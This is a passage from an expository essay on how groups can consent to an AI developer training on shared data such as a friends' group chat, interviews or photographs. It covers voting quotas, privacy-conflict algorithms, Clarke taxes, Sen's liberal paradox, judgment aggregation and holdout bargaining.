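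Hietanen reported that a few months afterwards nobody seemed to object strongly enough to complain. That is reassuring about the contributors who knew of the change, but it is little evidence about people like the author of the 2003 book. Contributors had agreed to let the Free Software Foundation write later versions of the licence, but they had not agreed in advance to obey a majority, and the Wikimedia Foundation added the vote itself. OpenStreetMap's new terms, which bind contributors to later two-thirds votes, are a much clearer case of prior consent to a voting rule.

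The licence also required later versions to be "similar in spirit" to the old one. Under both licences, strangers could already copy, change and sell the articles if they credited the contributors and kept the text free. The friends in the chat wrote only for each other, so a vote to train on their messages would depart much further from what they first accepted. A clause that let a majority change the terms, but only to terms similar in spirit, would not permit the training.

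## Rules that weigh how much each person minds

Suppose the five friends also have a party photograph in which Dan is visibly drunk. The other four look fine and would let a developer train on it without much thought, but Dan would be mortified. He would lose a majority vote four to one, because every vote counts the same however much the voter cares.

Raising the quota does not solve this. The formula for choosing a quota assumes that every objector loses the same amount, so a quota high enough to protect Dan would also let Ben block a holiday picture because he dislikes his haircut. To treat the two cases differently, a rule needs a measure of how strongly each person feels. Researchers who study photo sharing on social media have tried to infer this from people's privacy settings, or to reveal it by making people give something up for the outcome they want. Others have let people negotiate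 instead.

### A program that estimates who will give way

Such and Criado (2015), in *Resolving Multi-party Privacy Conflicts in Social Media*, designed a program to settle disputes over who may see a photograph of several people. Everyone in the picture first chooses which of their contacts can see it. The program then follows three steps:

1. It finds each contact whom one person would let in and another would keep out, and holds the picture back for the time being.
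2. It estimates how willing each person is to give way about that contact.
3. If nobody feels strongly, the majority decides, and whoever uploaded the picture breaks a tie. If people feel strongly on one side only, that side wins. If they feel strongly on both sides, the contact cannot see the picture.

A strong objection therefore always blocks sharing, while a strong wish to share prevails only over weak objections.

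For the estimate, the program uses a scale of closeness from 0 for strangers to 5 for best friends. In the simplest case, let *S* be how close a contact must be before a person lets them see the picture, and let *I* be the gap between *S* and the person's closeness to the disputed contact. The person's willingness to give way is then

½ × [(5 − *I*)/(5 + *I*) + (5 − *S*)/(5 + *S*)]

The program treats a willingness score above one half as willing to give way and anything else as a strong feeling. In the paper's example, Alice would show a picture to fairly distant friends, so her *S* is 2. Bob, who is also in the picture, wants his best friend to see it, but Alice barely knows this person (closeness 1) and says no. Her *I* is 1 and her willingness is 0.55, so she gives way. Bob also wants to include a relative whom Alice does not know (closeness 0). Her *I* is now 2 and her willingness is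 0.43. Bob is not close to the relative and doesn't mind much, so Alice wins. One step in closeness turned her mild objection into a strong one, even though closeness is only a rough guess.

The formula protects Dan. If he would show nobody the party picture, his *S* is 5 and the second fraction is zero. His willingness then cannot exceed one half, so he always blocks sharing. But Ben can also block sharing over his haircut by choosing the strictest setting, and the program cannot detect that he is exaggerating.

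### How well the estimate matched people's choices

Such and Criado tested the program with 50 volunteers. Each looked at ten photographs, imagined being a particular person in each one, and chose who could see it. The website then displayed a made-up disagreement. For example, a participant who had chosen to share a photograph only with close friends might read that the others wanted to include an acquaintance. Participants then said whether they would give way, which produced 500 answers in all.

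The researchers compared these answers with what four rules would have decided. Such and Criado's program matched the participants most often, followed by a veto for each person, majority voting, and letting the uploader decide, which was how most social media sites worked. Majority voting did worse than the veto because people who wanted to share a picture often backed down when it could harm someone else's privacy. The veto was still too strict in many cases, since people who preferred not to share often did not mind much. The program predicted that participants would give way in 283 of the 500 cases and hold firm in the other 217, and it was about equally accurate in both.

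This is decent evidence against the single-consent rule for photographs among friends, but the participants never faced a real friend who insisted. They were also deciding whether an acquaintance could see a picture, not whether a company could train on it.

The closeness scale has no obvious place for a company. One could treat the developer as a stranger, with closeness 0. Somebody who would show a chat only to close friends (*S* = 4) would then have a willingness of 0.11, which indicates a very strong objection. Somebody happy to show a landscape to distant acquaintances (*S* = 1) would have a willingness of 0.67 and give way. These results seem sensible, but they assume that people feel the same about a company as about a stranger, which the study did not examine.

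Even with a better experiment, someone who always gives way out of politeness would keep losing, because the program predicts what people will put up with. More accurate predictions would only make them lose more reliably. Such and Criado partly avoid this problem because their program only proposes a solution, and anyone who rejects it can go back to negotiating in person. They also suggest that users could choose to accept every proposal automatically, which may be reasonable for holiday pictures but would be a poor way to get Dan's permission for training.

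### Paying to get one's way

A payment can discourage exaggeration. In 1971 the economist Edward Clarke described a tax that makes it pointless to overstate or understate how much one cares about a group decision. Squicciarini, Shehab and Paci (2009), in *Collective Privacy Management in Social Networks*, applied a version of it to pictures that concern several people:

1. Each person privately states how many credits each possible setting is worth to them.
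2. The setting with the highest total wins.
3. Anyone whose figures changed the result pays a tax equal to what the others lose because of that change. Everyone else pays nothing.

Suppose training on the party picture is worth 10 credits each to Ana and Ben and 5 each to Chloe and Eva, and keeping it out is worth 50 to Dan. The picture is kept out, by 50 credits to 30. Dan pays 30, because the others would have gained that much if he had not taken part.

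Dan cannot gain by lying. He pays 30 whether he says 31 or 500, because the tax depends only on the others' figures. If he says 20 to save money, he loses a decision that was worth 50 to him. If keeping the picture out were really worth only 20 and he said 50, he would pay 30 for something worth 20. The method also works with more than two options. In an example from Squicciarini and colleagues, one person wants a picture to be private, another wants it visible to friends and a third wants it public, so a vote would tie. The values they state for these settings add up to 4.5, 7 and 6 respectively, so the friends-only setting wins.

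The protection against lying works only when people act alone. If Ana and Ben agree beforehand to say 100 each, permission wins by 210 to 50. Permission would still win if either one were removed, so neither changed the result alone and neither pays any tax. Friends who share a chat can easily make such a deal.

Payment also favours people who have more to spend. If the credits were money, Dan, who has just lost his job, might be able to offer only 20 and would lose however much he minded. Squicciarini and colleagues use credits that people earn on the site by posting pictures and recognising others as co-owners. Such and Criado object that users with large balances could then decide matters by themselves. These credits would also go mostly to people who post a lot, so people who guard their privacy would have the fewest credits to defend it with.

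Somebody also has to receive the tax. If the friends divided it according to their bids, they would again have a reason to bid dishonestly. If it were real money and went to the developer, the developer would profit from asking for pictures that people hate to give away.

A more basic objection is that Dan should not have to pay at all. The tax makes sense for a shared thermostat, where everyone has an equal claim and each person's choice burdens the others. But anyone who accepts that training on a picture of Dan drunk requires his permission will see the 30 credits as a charge for a right he already had. The tax might suit people who have all agreed to share some pictures and are arguing over which ones, but it is a poor substitute for consent.

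### Whether people can put a number on it

Squicciarini and colleagues acknowledge that their method requires people to know what each setting is worth to them. They suggest basing that value on how many people would see the picture. This is little help with training, because nobody can say how many people will use a model or whether it will reproduce anything from the picture. They also accept that bidding on hundreds of pictures would be tedious, and propose reusing the group's decisions about similar ones. In *PANO* (Ulusoy and Yolum, 2018), software agents bid on users' behalf, which saves effort, but each agent still has to find out how much its user minds.

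People can learn the rules of an auction. In *Analyzing Privacy Dynamics within Groups using Gamified Auctions*, Aydin, Ulusoy and colleagues (2025) trained 46 people to play a bidding game, and 38 passed a quiz on it at the first attempt. But most had a master's degree or a doctorate, and learning the rules is easier than knowing what a picture is worth.

Forty participants completed the game. Each took 16 photographs of themselves imitating emojis, and a website combined every photograph with pictures of three other people to look like a screenshot of a video call. The participant bid for or against sharing the result, saw how the others had chosen, and could then change sides or bid again. Software placed the bids for the other three people. Each participant started with 50 credits, received 10 more for each picture and could bid at most 20, which prevented anyone from buying every decision.

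Participants reversed 36 of their 280 initial decisions to share (13 per cent) but only 16 of their 360 initial decisions not to share (4 per cent). This fits Such and Criado's finding that people often back down from sharing when someone else objects. In 12 of the 13 cases where a participant on the losing side switched from no to yes, that participant had been the only one against sharing. Showing people each other's votes may therefore put pressure on the person these rules should protect.

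Participants who were ahead changed sides in only 7 of 453 cases. In 101 of the others, they kept their choice although most of the other players disagreed. Bidding could put a determined minority ahead, but it did not make people more considerate. This was partly because participants earned lottery tickets for staying on the winning side. Winners also paid their own bids, unlike under the Clarke tax, so they had a reason to bid less than a decision was worth to them. In 122 cases, a participant who was ahead lowered their bid, mostly to save credits for later.

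### Talking it over

People who negotiate don't have to put a number on their feelings. In *Bring Privacy To The Table*, Zhou, Goel and Agarwal (2024) asked ten groups, each with a homeowner and two guests, to agree on settings for four imaginary devices, such as a camera in the kitchen and a smart speaker in the bathroom. An app asked each person what bothered them and suggested compromises. The groups agreed in 39 of 40 cases, which is the 97.5 per cent that Kyi and colleagues cite. The app probably helped, because in an earlier trial four groups had 15 minutes to settle two devices by conversation alone, and only one group finished both.

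Zhou and colleagues then worked out what three fixed rules would have decided and asked the participants how satisfied they were with each result.

| How the group decides | Participants satisfied, out of 30 |
|---|---|
| Negotiation with the app | 25 |
| Majority vote | 17 |
| Veto (the most private setting anyone chose) | 17 |
| Homeowner decides | 15 |

Majority voting and the veto tied here, although the veto had done better with photographs. This may be because blocking a photograph deprives the others of very little, while a guest's veto can switch off a function the homeowner bought the device for. Only one homeowner in ten was satisfied with how many functions the veto preserved.

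Negotiation did well partly because the devices had several functions, so people could trade. The groups switched off or toned down 73.5 per cent of the functions that made guests uncomfortable, and the guests accepted the rest. The five friends could similarly leave out the messages about Dan's job, or let an AI system search the chat without training on it. If the developer offers only a yes or a no, they have much less to trade. The guests could also ask for different settings on their next visit, which Dan could not do once training had finished.

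Even a good negotiation needs a rule for what happens if it fails, and that rule affects the bargaining from the start. If Ana can hand over the chat when the talks break down, Dan has to take whatever she offers, but if the chat stays private by default, he can wait.

None of these experiments concerned AI training. The closest recent evidence comes from *Creating Group Rules with AI* (Nayak, Shahid and colleagues, 2026), an interview study that asked 20 WhatsApp group administrators in India whether they would let Meta's AI assistant read their group's messages to suggest rules. Many felt they had no right to decide this alone and wanted each member's explicit consent, which members could later withdraw. Almost all opposed sharing messages about health or politics, but they were broadly willing to share links to news articles and videos.

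The sample was small, young and college-educated, and the administrators reacted to mock-ups. Still, they would hold the power under a single-consent rule, and many of them did not want it. Their other condition was that members can withdraw consent, which is feasible for an assistant that reads messages when someone asks it a question. Nayak and colleagues did not ask about training, where withdrawing consent has much less effect.

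## Personal rights inside a collective vote

The friends would have less to negotiate if each controlled a separate record and decided about it alone. But because people also care what happens to each other's records, a group may have no option that respects both personal control and its members' shared wishes.

### Two interviews

Suppose the five friends once shared a house, and a local history project interviewed each of them about it. A developer wants to train an AI model on one interview and is choosing between Ana's and Ben's. Ana would rather the developer used neither, but she prefers her own to Ben's because Ben exaggerates. Ben wants the model to learn about the house, so he would rather the developer used his interview than neither, but he prefers Ana's because he thinks she tells the story better.

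| Ranking | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Best | Neither | Ana's interview |
| Middle | Ana's interview | Ben's interview |
| Worst | Ben's interview | Neither |

It seems reasonable that each person should decide about their own interview, and that the group should follow any preference both of them share. Applied to each pair of outcomes, these principles give:

- Neither ranks above Ana's interview, because the only difference is whether the developer uses hers, and she would rather it didn't.
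- Ben's interview ranks above neither, because the only difference is whether the developer uses his, and he would rather it did.
- Ana's interview ranks above Ben's, because both of them prefer it.

These rankings form a circle. Whichever outcome the group picks, one of the principles favours a different one.

The economist Amartya Sen proved a general version in *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal* (1970). Any rule that follows unanimous preferences and gives at least two people each the final say over one pair of outcomes will fail to produce a consistent choice for some set of individual rankings. In Sen's example, retold in an article on the economics website Econlib, a prude and a lewd man disagree about which of them should read *Lady Chatterley's Lover*. Individual control can therefore conflict with majority voting and even with a principle that applies only when everybody agrees.

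If Ana and Ben each use their rights separately, she refuses, he agrees, and the developer trains on his interview, although both would have preferred hers. Both could do better with a deal in which Ana offers her interview and Ben withdraws his. But if the developer is willing to take both, Ben has a reason to break the deal. Once the developer has trained on Ana's interview, he gains by offering his as well, and she cannot take hers back. She would need his refusal to be binding before she agreed.

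### Rights that conflict with each other

The philosopher Allan Gibbard found that personal rights can conflict even without the principle about shared preferences. Suppose the developer will take both interviews, one or neither, and each person has the final say between any two outcomes that differ only in whether their own interview is included. Ana wants hers included only if Ben's is, so that the model gets both sides. Ben wants his included only if Ana's is not, because he doesn't want anyone to compare them. If both are in, Ben withdraws, and Ana then withdraws because hers would be the only one. With neither in, Ben offers his again and Ana follows, so Ana or Ben rejects each of the four possible outcomes.

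Gibbard's first repair was to protect a person's choice only when it does not depend on what others do (Samet and Schmeidler, 1998, *Between Liberalism and Democracy*). This removes the circle just described but not Sen's, because in Sen's case Ana wants to keep her interview out whatever Ben does.

Gibbard's next version lets a right lapse when using it would backfire. Karni (1976), in *Collective Rationality, Unanimity and Liberal Ethics*, notes that this version is consistent with Sen's other conditions. Ana's refusal would lead the developer to use Ben's interview, the outcome she likes least, so her right lapses and the developer gets her interview. She may well have agreed to this deal. But the rule infers her waiver from her ranking when someone should ask her, and Such and Criado's program, which predicts who will give way, has the same weakness.

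### Rights as limits on the options

The libertarian Robert Nozick thought Sen had misunderstood what a right does. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (Nozick, 1974), he argues that rights "set the constraints within which a social choice is to be made" rather than rank outcomes for the group. If Nozick has a right to live in New York or Massachusetts and chooses Massachusetts, his choice removes outcomes in which he lives in New York from the set to be ranked.

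On this view, Ana's refusal removes her interview from the list, and Ben's agreement removes the option of using neither. Only Ben's interview remains, so there is no circle. If several options were left, such as different developers or different terms for using Ben's interview, the group could vote on those. Applying individual rights before voting makes sense for shared data, because a vote could then settle many details without overriding anyone's refusal.

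Nozick's account removes the contradiction, but both friends still prefer an outcome they did not get. Later economists developed the idea by describing rights as the moves a person may make in a game. Gotoh, Suzumura and Yoshihara review this work in *On the Libertarian Assignment of Individual Rights* (2003). They report that its proponents did not claim to have removed the conflict, and that several versions of it reappear in the games. They also quote Sen's reply that "we must not be too impressed by the 'form' of the 'game forms'", since somebody must first decide which moves each person has.

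Shared data makes it hard to decide which choices belong to one person alone. Gotoh and colleagues contrast choosing a shirt, which everyone agrees is private, with smoking in a public place, where society must first decide whether the smoker has a right to smoke or the others have a right to clean air. An interview in which Ana talks only about her own cooking is like choosing a shirt, while one in which she describes Ben's drinking is closer to smoking in public. The economist Michael Farrell proposed that the group should have no say over purely private differences, but he admitted that where to draw the line would remain a major political issue.

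Where the line is drawn also affects how seriously to take Sen's paradox. Samet and Schmeidler show that personal rights no longer conflict with shared preferences if each person cares first about their own record and only then about other people's. Any alternative to what people chose would change the decision on at least one person's record, and that person would object. Ana and Ben don't meet this condition, because each cares most about the other's interview.

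Critics can call such preferences meddling when they concern what another adult reads. Whether that criticism applies to an interview depends on whom the interview concerns. If Ben's interview does not concern Ana, her wish to keep it out should carry little weight with the group. If it does concern her, she has good reason to mind, but then Ben should not have had the final say alone. Either way, one of the principles behind the paradox looks weaker. Most real interviews concern the speaker a great deal and the others somewhat, which suggests giving the speaker a larger say than the others, but not the only say.

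### How many others must agree

Samet and Schmeidler studied rules of this kind. In their model, each member of a group states which members, including themselves, have some qualification, such as being eligible to stand for office, and a rule turns these opinions into a list of qualified members. For the interviews, "qualified" can mean that the developer may include that person's interview.

Their rules differ in one number, the support *s*. A person's own answer about their interview stands if at least *s* people, including that person, give the same answer. Otherwise the opposite answer prevails. Suppose Dan refuses to let the developer use his interview:

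| Support *s* | Friends who must back Dan's refusal | Friends needed to override it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | Nobody can |
| 2 | 1 | All 4 |
| 3 | 2 | 3 |

With *s* = 1, each person decides alone. With *s* = 3, a simple majority of the five decides, and Dan's opinion counts no more than anyone else's. The same numbers apply if Dan wants his interview included and the others object. In groups with an even number of members, the highest value of *s* gives people no say over their own interviews. Among four people, for example, a majority of the other three decides whether to include Dan's.

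Samet and Schmeidler proved that these are the only rules that meet four conditions:

- **Monotonicity:** if more people come to favour including an interview, that cannot cause the group to exclude it.
- **Independence:** the decision on Dan's interview depends only on opinions about Dan's interview.
- **Duality:** asking whose interviews to include gives the same division as asking whose to leave out.
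- **Symmetry:** the result does not depend on names. If Dan and Eva swap names, their interviews swap with them.

None of these conditions gives people special say over their own interviews, but symmetry allows it because each person stays attached to their own interview when names change. A stricter condition, that it never matters who holds which opinion, would ignore that attachment. It leaves only majority rule when the number of voters is odd, much as in May's theorem, and no rule when it is even. Someone who thinks Dan's voice should count for more on Dan's interview therefore has a reason to reject the stricter condition.

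The theorem does not determine *s*. Samet and Schmeidler show that adding a requirement they call self-determination to monotonicity, independence and duality leaves only *s* = 1. Under self-determination, once the group has decided whose interviews to include, a change of mind by the people it left out must not affect the ones it included. This suits their example of a nation deciding who belongs to it, but it suits shared data much less well, because Eva may have kept her own interview out and still appear throughout Dan's.

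Values of *s* between the extremes don't fit consent very well either. With *s* = 2, Dan can offer his interview unless all four others object, which seems reasonable if the interview says a lot about them. But the same number also sets how much support he needs to withhold it, so the four of them can hand it over against his will. The permission argument for unanimity rules this out.

### Why a veto breaks duality

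When everyone has a veto, the same opinions can produce different answers depending on how the question is worded. Suppose the friends require everyone's approval for each interview, and four of them approve Chloe's while Eva objects. If the project asks whose interviews the developer may use, Chloe's is excluded because Eva objected. If it asks whose interviews the developer must leave out, and again requires unanimity, Chloe's is included because only Eva named it. Samet and Schmeidler use this rule as their example of one that meets all the conditions except duality.

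Duality is attractive when the group is only classifying people, because asking who is "tall" should divide them the same way as asking who is "not tall". Consent to training is more like consent to surgery, where a refusal counts for more than a yes. The group can prevent manipulation through wording by stating in advance that training is the use that needs approval.

This argument supports Dan's veto over his own interview better than Eva's veto over Chloe's. Like the sender of threats, Eva could use hers to hide her own bad behaviour. A group can give Dan the final no without giving everyone one, as Ju (2004), in *Rights and Consent*, makes possible by setting separate quotas for a person's yes and no. With five friends, counting the person whose interview it is, the quotas could be:

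| Rule | Needed for the person's yes to stand | Needed for their no to stand | Meets duality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each decides alone | 1 | 1 | Yes |
| Own veto, with some support for a yes | 3 | 1 | No |
| Everyone must agree | 5 | 1 | No |
| Majority | 3 | 3 | Yes |

The rule in the second row is probably the best of these for an interview that also concerns the others. Dan can always refuse, and if he wants to take part, two friends must agree. The rule's weakness is that it gives all the friends' votes equal weight. If Dan's interview describes Eva's illness, her objection should matter more than Ben's, but approvals from Ana and Ben would be enough to override her.

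Ju's model offers a partial answer because it does not assume one issue for each person. The group could treat the passage about Eva's illness as a separate issue and give Eva the special say over it. For a child's interview, a parent could have that say. *Alternative Axioms in Group Identification Problems* (2019) examines conditions under which one person's opinion decides whether another belongs to the group, and mentions children and students as cases where liberal societies allow this.

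Separate quotas also affect how easily a developer can rig the list of voters. Yang and Dimitrov (2016), in *How Hard Is It to Control A Group?*, asked whether an outsider could get certain people included by adding or removing voters. When each person decides alone, neither tactic works. When a person's no always stands but their yes needs a fixed number of supporters, removing voters never helps, but adding sympathetic ones can. If both answers need support from others, both tactics can work.

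The protection against removing voters depends on the quota being a fixed number. A rule that requires three approvals still requires three however many people the developer removes from the list. Under unanimity, the number of approvals required falls with each removal, so a developer can get its way by leaving out the person who objects.

Sen's problem also arises in Ju's model. Suppose Ana, Ben and Chloe each want their own interview left out and the other two included, and each wants as many of the three decisions as possible to go their way. If each has a veto over their own interview, the developer gets none of them, and each person gets their way on one decision out of three. If the developer took all three interviews, each person would get their way on two. Ju shows that when preferences are this simple, every rule that satisfies independence and symmetry, and never selects an outcome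 when another would be better for everyone, is close to majority rule.

Those preferences assume, however, that Ana cares no more about the decision on her own interview than about the one on Ben's. If she would accept not getting her way on the other two interviews to keep hers out, and Ben and Chloe feel the same about theirs, none of them wants the trade. Ju's result therefore applies better to choosing photographs for a club newsletter than to deciding what a company may do with private interviews.

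### Majorities that contradict each other

Independence lets a group decide about each interview separately, but consent often comes with conditions that connect the questions. Suppose Ana, Ben and Chloe, who share a smaller chat, vote on three statements about a developer's request. Ben trusts the developer to remove their names but thinks training on private messages is wrong anyway. Chloe would accept training on anonymised messages but doesn't believe the developer will anonymise them properly.

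| | The data will be anonymised | If it is anonymised, training is acceptable | Training is acceptable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ben | Yes | No | No |
| Chloe | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The majority's answers contradict each other even though each person's answers are consistent. Two of the three people accept that the data will be anonymised, two accept that training on anonymised data is fine, and two reject the conclusion that training on this data is fine.

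Legal scholars first noticed this problem in courts. One judge may find a valid contract but no breach, another may find a breach but no valid contract, and a third may find both. Majorities then find a valid contract and a breach, although only one judge would hold the defendant liable. List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, showed that the problem is general. No method can guarantee a complete and consistent group view if it accepts any consistent individual views, counts everyone equally, and decides every statement in the same way from the votes on that statement alone.

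The friends could vote only on the reasons, meaning the first two statements, and accept whatever follows from them. The developer would then get the chat, which it would not get if they voted only on the outcome. Voting on reasons helps a court, which must explain its decisions and treat later cases alike. It could also help the friends, because the reasons they accept would show when permission had lapsed.

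As a way of getting consent, though, voting on reasons has a serious flaw, because it can approve something that everyone rejects. Reasons can justify a decision, but they can't replace the permission of the people it affects. In another of List and Pettit's examples, three employees consider giving up a pay rise to buy a safety device. Each thinks the sacrifice worthwhile only if the danger is serious, the device works and the loss is bearable, and each doubts a different one of these. Every reason gets two votes out of three, yet all three employees reject the sacrifice. The same could happen to the friends if each would accept training only if the developer kept three promises, and each distrusted a different promise. A vote on the promises would then permit training that none of them had agreed to.

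Whoever sets the ballot would also have a good deal of power. A developer that knew the friends' views would ask them to vote on the reasons, while an opponent of training would ask them to vote on the outcome. If the vote were on the reasons, Ben could block the training he opposes by falsely saying he did not expect the data to be anonymised, which would make the first statement fail.

The friends can avoid the contradiction by talking until their views line up. Majorities are consistent if an odd number of people can stand in a row so that, on every statement, all those who say yes are on one side and all those who say no are on the other. The three friends cannot form such a row now, because each is alone on one statement and would have to stand at an end, and a row has only two ends. If the developer convinced Chloe that it would anonymise the messages, she would accept all three statements,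 and the majority would be consistent. The friends can also let one person or body decide, but then they would give up equal votes.

A higher quota also prevents the contradiction. Suppose more than two thirds of a group accepted that the data will be anonymised, more than two thirds accepted that training on anonymised data is acceptable, and more than two thirds held that training is not acceptable. Fewer than a third would then dissent from each claim, so at least one person would have to accept all three, which no consistent person can. A three-quarters rule therefore cannot produce this contradiction, and unanimity cannot produce one with any number of linked statements. However, a higher quota may leave the group with no view, as in the friends' vote, where no statement reaches three quarters in either direction. That would be awkward for a court, which has to decide the case, but it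 matters little for consent, since a group without a view can say no.

The first statement is a prediction about whether the developer will anonymise the messages, and the friends may not need to vote on it. They can instead vote on a condition, that the developer may train on the chat only after an independent check has confirmed that nobody in it is identifiable. Ana and Chloe can both say yes to this, because Chloe no longer has to trust a promise. The check must come before training and cover identifying details as well as names. Ben would still say no, because he objects to training on private messages whether or not anyone can identify him, so this condition would win a majority but not unanimous consent.

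## Holdouts

If the friends need everyone's agreement, Ben's objection to training on private messages blocks the deal, and no check on anonymity will change his answer. Other groups lose a deal that every member would have accepted, perhaps because one member changed phones and never saw the request, or because one is refusing for now in the hope of more money. These cases need different remedies, and the moral case for a veto clearly covers only Ben's refusal.

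If each party has a 90 per cent chance of agreeing, a group of twenty is unanimous only 12 per cent of the time. Suppose ten people in every hundred don't agree, because the developer cannot reach four of them, three object and three want more money. Even if the developer reached everybody and nobody bargained, the three objectors would remain. A group of twenty would then be unanimous 54 per cent of the time (0.97²⁰), and a group of a hundred only 5 per cent (0.97¹⁰⁰).

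### People who cannot answer

When OpenStreetMap changed its licence, contributors who did not reply were a far bigger obstacle than those who refused. Offering more money does not help with people who never see the offer. A group can only change the default for them, set a deadline or let someone else answer on their behalf.

Under the European Union's Orphan Works Directive of 2012, a library that searches diligently for a work's co-authors and cannot find them all may put the work online with the permission of those it did find. A missing author who turns up later can end the use and claim compensation. This amounts to unanimity among the people the library can find. It works because a library can take a page down, which a developer could not do with a work used to train a model. A developer would also benefit from searching badly under this rule.

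### Asking for a larger share

Bargaining can ruin a deal even when nobody objects to the use. In 1838 the French economist Antoine-Augustin Cournot analysed this problem for a buyer who needs every part of a product when each part belongs to a different seller (Kominers and Weyl, 2010, *Concordance among Holdouts*).

Suppose a developer will pay some amount between $0 and $100 for a whole chat. The members don't know the amount and think every figure in that range equally likely. A single owner would ask for $50 and sell half the time. If several owners each name a price for their own consent, and each does the best they can given the others' prices, the result is:

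| Owners | Price each asks | Total price | Chance of a sale | Group's average income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $50.00 | $50.00 | 50% | $25.00 |
| 5 | $16.67 | $83.33 | 17% | $13.89 |
| 20 | $4.76 | $95.24 | 5% | $4.54 |

An owner who adds a dollar to their price keeps the whole dollar if the sale goes through, but the other owners bear most of the loss if it falls through. So each owner asks for too much, and the group earns less than a single owner would. In *Holdout in the Assembly of Complements*, Kominers and Weyl cite a 1978 proof by Bergstrom that the chance of a sale approaches zero as the number of such owners grows.

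The legal scholar Michael Heller called this kind of failure "the tragedy of the anticommons" in 1998. In an anticommons, a resource goes to waste because too many people can stop others from using it, whereas a commons, such as an open pasture, wears out because too many people can use it. *Buying from a Group* (Haghpanah, Kuvalekar and Lipnowski, 2024) describes Heller's example, the empty shopfronts in prime parts of Moscow after the Soviet Union collapsed. It also reports that some Indian states, such as Gujarat, until recently required every resident's consent to redevelop an apartment block.

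Removing the veto can fail too. The government of West Bengal took 997 acres from farmers so that Tata Motors could build a car factory, but protests drove the factory out of the state. Leaving a chat out of training data also wastes less than leaving a shop empty, because the chat's members can still read and write in it.

### Why a better offer is not enough

The developer could try to prevent bargaining by naming one price and refusing to negotiate. Suppose training would cost each party between $0 and $100, counting lost privacy, with every amount equally likely. Only the party knows its own cost. The record is worth $80 per party to the developer, which offers each party $60.

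A deal with five people is worth $400 and costs them a total of $250 on average. In 99 per cent of such groups the total cost is below $400, so the deal is worth making. But each person accepts only if their own cost is below $60, so all five accept only 7.8 per cent of the time (0.6⁵). Twenty people all accept about 0.004 per cent of the time. If the developer offered each person the full $80 and kept nothing, five people would all accept 33 per cent of the time and twenty people 1 per cent.

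A better-designed scheme does not solve the problem in large groups. Mailath and Postlewaite (1990), in *Asymmetric Information Bargaining Problems with Many Agents*, studied yes-or-no decisions that require unanimous agreement, when each person privately knows what a yes is worth to them. They proved that, under mild conditions and with independent valuations, the probability that the group agrees to a worthwhile deal approaches zero as the group grows. They also gave an example in which everybody knows the deal is worth making and it still almost never happens.

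People who object only slightly have a reason to pretend that they object strongly. Suppose a developer raises its price from $40 to $41 and about one more person in a hundred accepts. The developer pays that person $41, plus an extra dollar to each of the forty who would have accepted anyway. The additional person in effect costs $81, about twice what they lose. Economists call this figure the virtual cost. It averages $100 in this example, which is the most anyone could actually lose. The average in a large group is almost certain to be close to $100, so a voluntary scheme cannot pay for itself if the record is worth only $80 per party.

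Haghpanah and colleagues worked out the most profitable scheme for a buyer who must pay every owner the same price per share. The deal goes ahead if the buyer's benefit exceeds a weighted average of the owners' virtual costs, with more weight on owners who are likely to be more reluctant. The price depends on what all the owners report, and the scheme always earns the buyer more than a fixed price. In the example, five people would reach a deal 22.5 per cent of the time under this scheme, against 13 per cent at the most profitable fixed price of about $67. With twenty people, the scheme succeeds only about 6 per cent of the time.

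The assumption that one person's reluctance to share data is independent of another's matters a great deal. Members of a family may all find their genomes sensitive for the same reason, such as a hereditary illness. Pesendorfer (1998), in *Pollution Claim Settlements under Correlated Information*, found that a large group of neighbours of a polluting plant can reach the efficient decision when the harm they suffer is linked in this way. In the simplest version, people who report high harm receive money only if everyone else reports high harm too. Someone who suffers little harm thinks this very unlikely in a large group, so they gain almost nothing by lying.

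This scheme is voluntary only in a limited sense. A neighbour who minds the plant a lot takes part for a small chance of a large payment, and usually gets nothing if the plant opens. Few people would give up their medical history for a chance like that.

### What a vote does to the price

A vote makes agreement much easier. If the developer offers $60 to people with the costs described above, the chance of approval is:

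| Parties | Majority | Three quarters | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 68% | 34% | 7.8% |
| 20 | 76% | 13% | 0.004% |
| 100 | 97% | 0.1% | Practically zero |

A large group will almost certainly approve an offer if the share of members who find it acceptable is above the quota, and reject it if the share is below. Here 60 per cent find $60 acceptable, which is enough under majority rule but not under a three-quarters rule.

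When a hundred people approve the offer by majority, about forty of them have costs above $60. They lose $20 each on average, and nobody compensates them. The other sixty gain $30 each on average, so the group is about $1,000 better off overall. As with the club of 300, a few very large losses could cancel that gain.

The quota also affects what the developer offers. In *Strategic Voting over Strategic Proposals* (2014), a proposer chooses between a generous offer and a mean one that voters are less likely to accept. The paper concludes that large groups decide correctly under majority rule and make mistakes under unanimity. But the correct decision can be to accept a worse offer than the group would have received under another rule. With five friends and a record worth $80 per party, a profit-seeking developer would offer about $52 each under majority rule and $67 under unanimity. In a very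 large group under majority rule, it would need to offer only a little over $50, and nearly half the members would lose from the deal. Offers are higher under unanimity, but far fewer people ever receive the money.

### Concordance

Kominers and Weyl designed a method, which they call Concordance, that tries to keep some of the veto's protection while allowing large groups to sell. The group acts as if it were a single owner, and no member can block a sale simply by refusing. For the five friends it would work as follows:

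1. Before any offer, an outsider fixes each friend's share of the payment, for example 20 per cent each.
2. The developer offers one sum for the whole chat, for example $300, or $60 each.
3. Each friend privately states what the training would cost them.
4. If the offer covers the total, the training goes ahead and the friends divide the money according to their shares. If not, the developer gets nothing and pays nothing.
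5. Anyone whose figure changed the outcome pays a Clarke tax, as in the bidding over photographs.

Suppose the training would cost Ana and Ben $20 each and Chloe and Eva $30 each. If it would cost Dan $150, the total is $250 and the training goes ahead. Dan receives $60, which leaves him $90 worse off. If it would cost him $250, the total is $350 and the training does not happen. The other four would have gained $140, receiving $240 for costs of $100, so Dan pays a $140 tax to keep his words out of the model.

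Concordance guarantees that the group never sells for less than its members' total stated cost. Each member who accepts the others' decision is also guaranteed a minimum payment based on the others' stated costs. With equal shares, that minimum is the average of what the others say the training would cost them, so Dan could receive as little as $25 for a loss of $150.

More accurate shares would help Dan. He would have received $180 if the outsider had known that he bore 60 per cent of the total cost. Kominers and Weyl had land in mind, where assessors already estimate what each plot is worth. Nobody can assess a chat that way without reading it and knowing which message Dan wants forgotten, and sharing the payment by number of messages would give him only a fifth.

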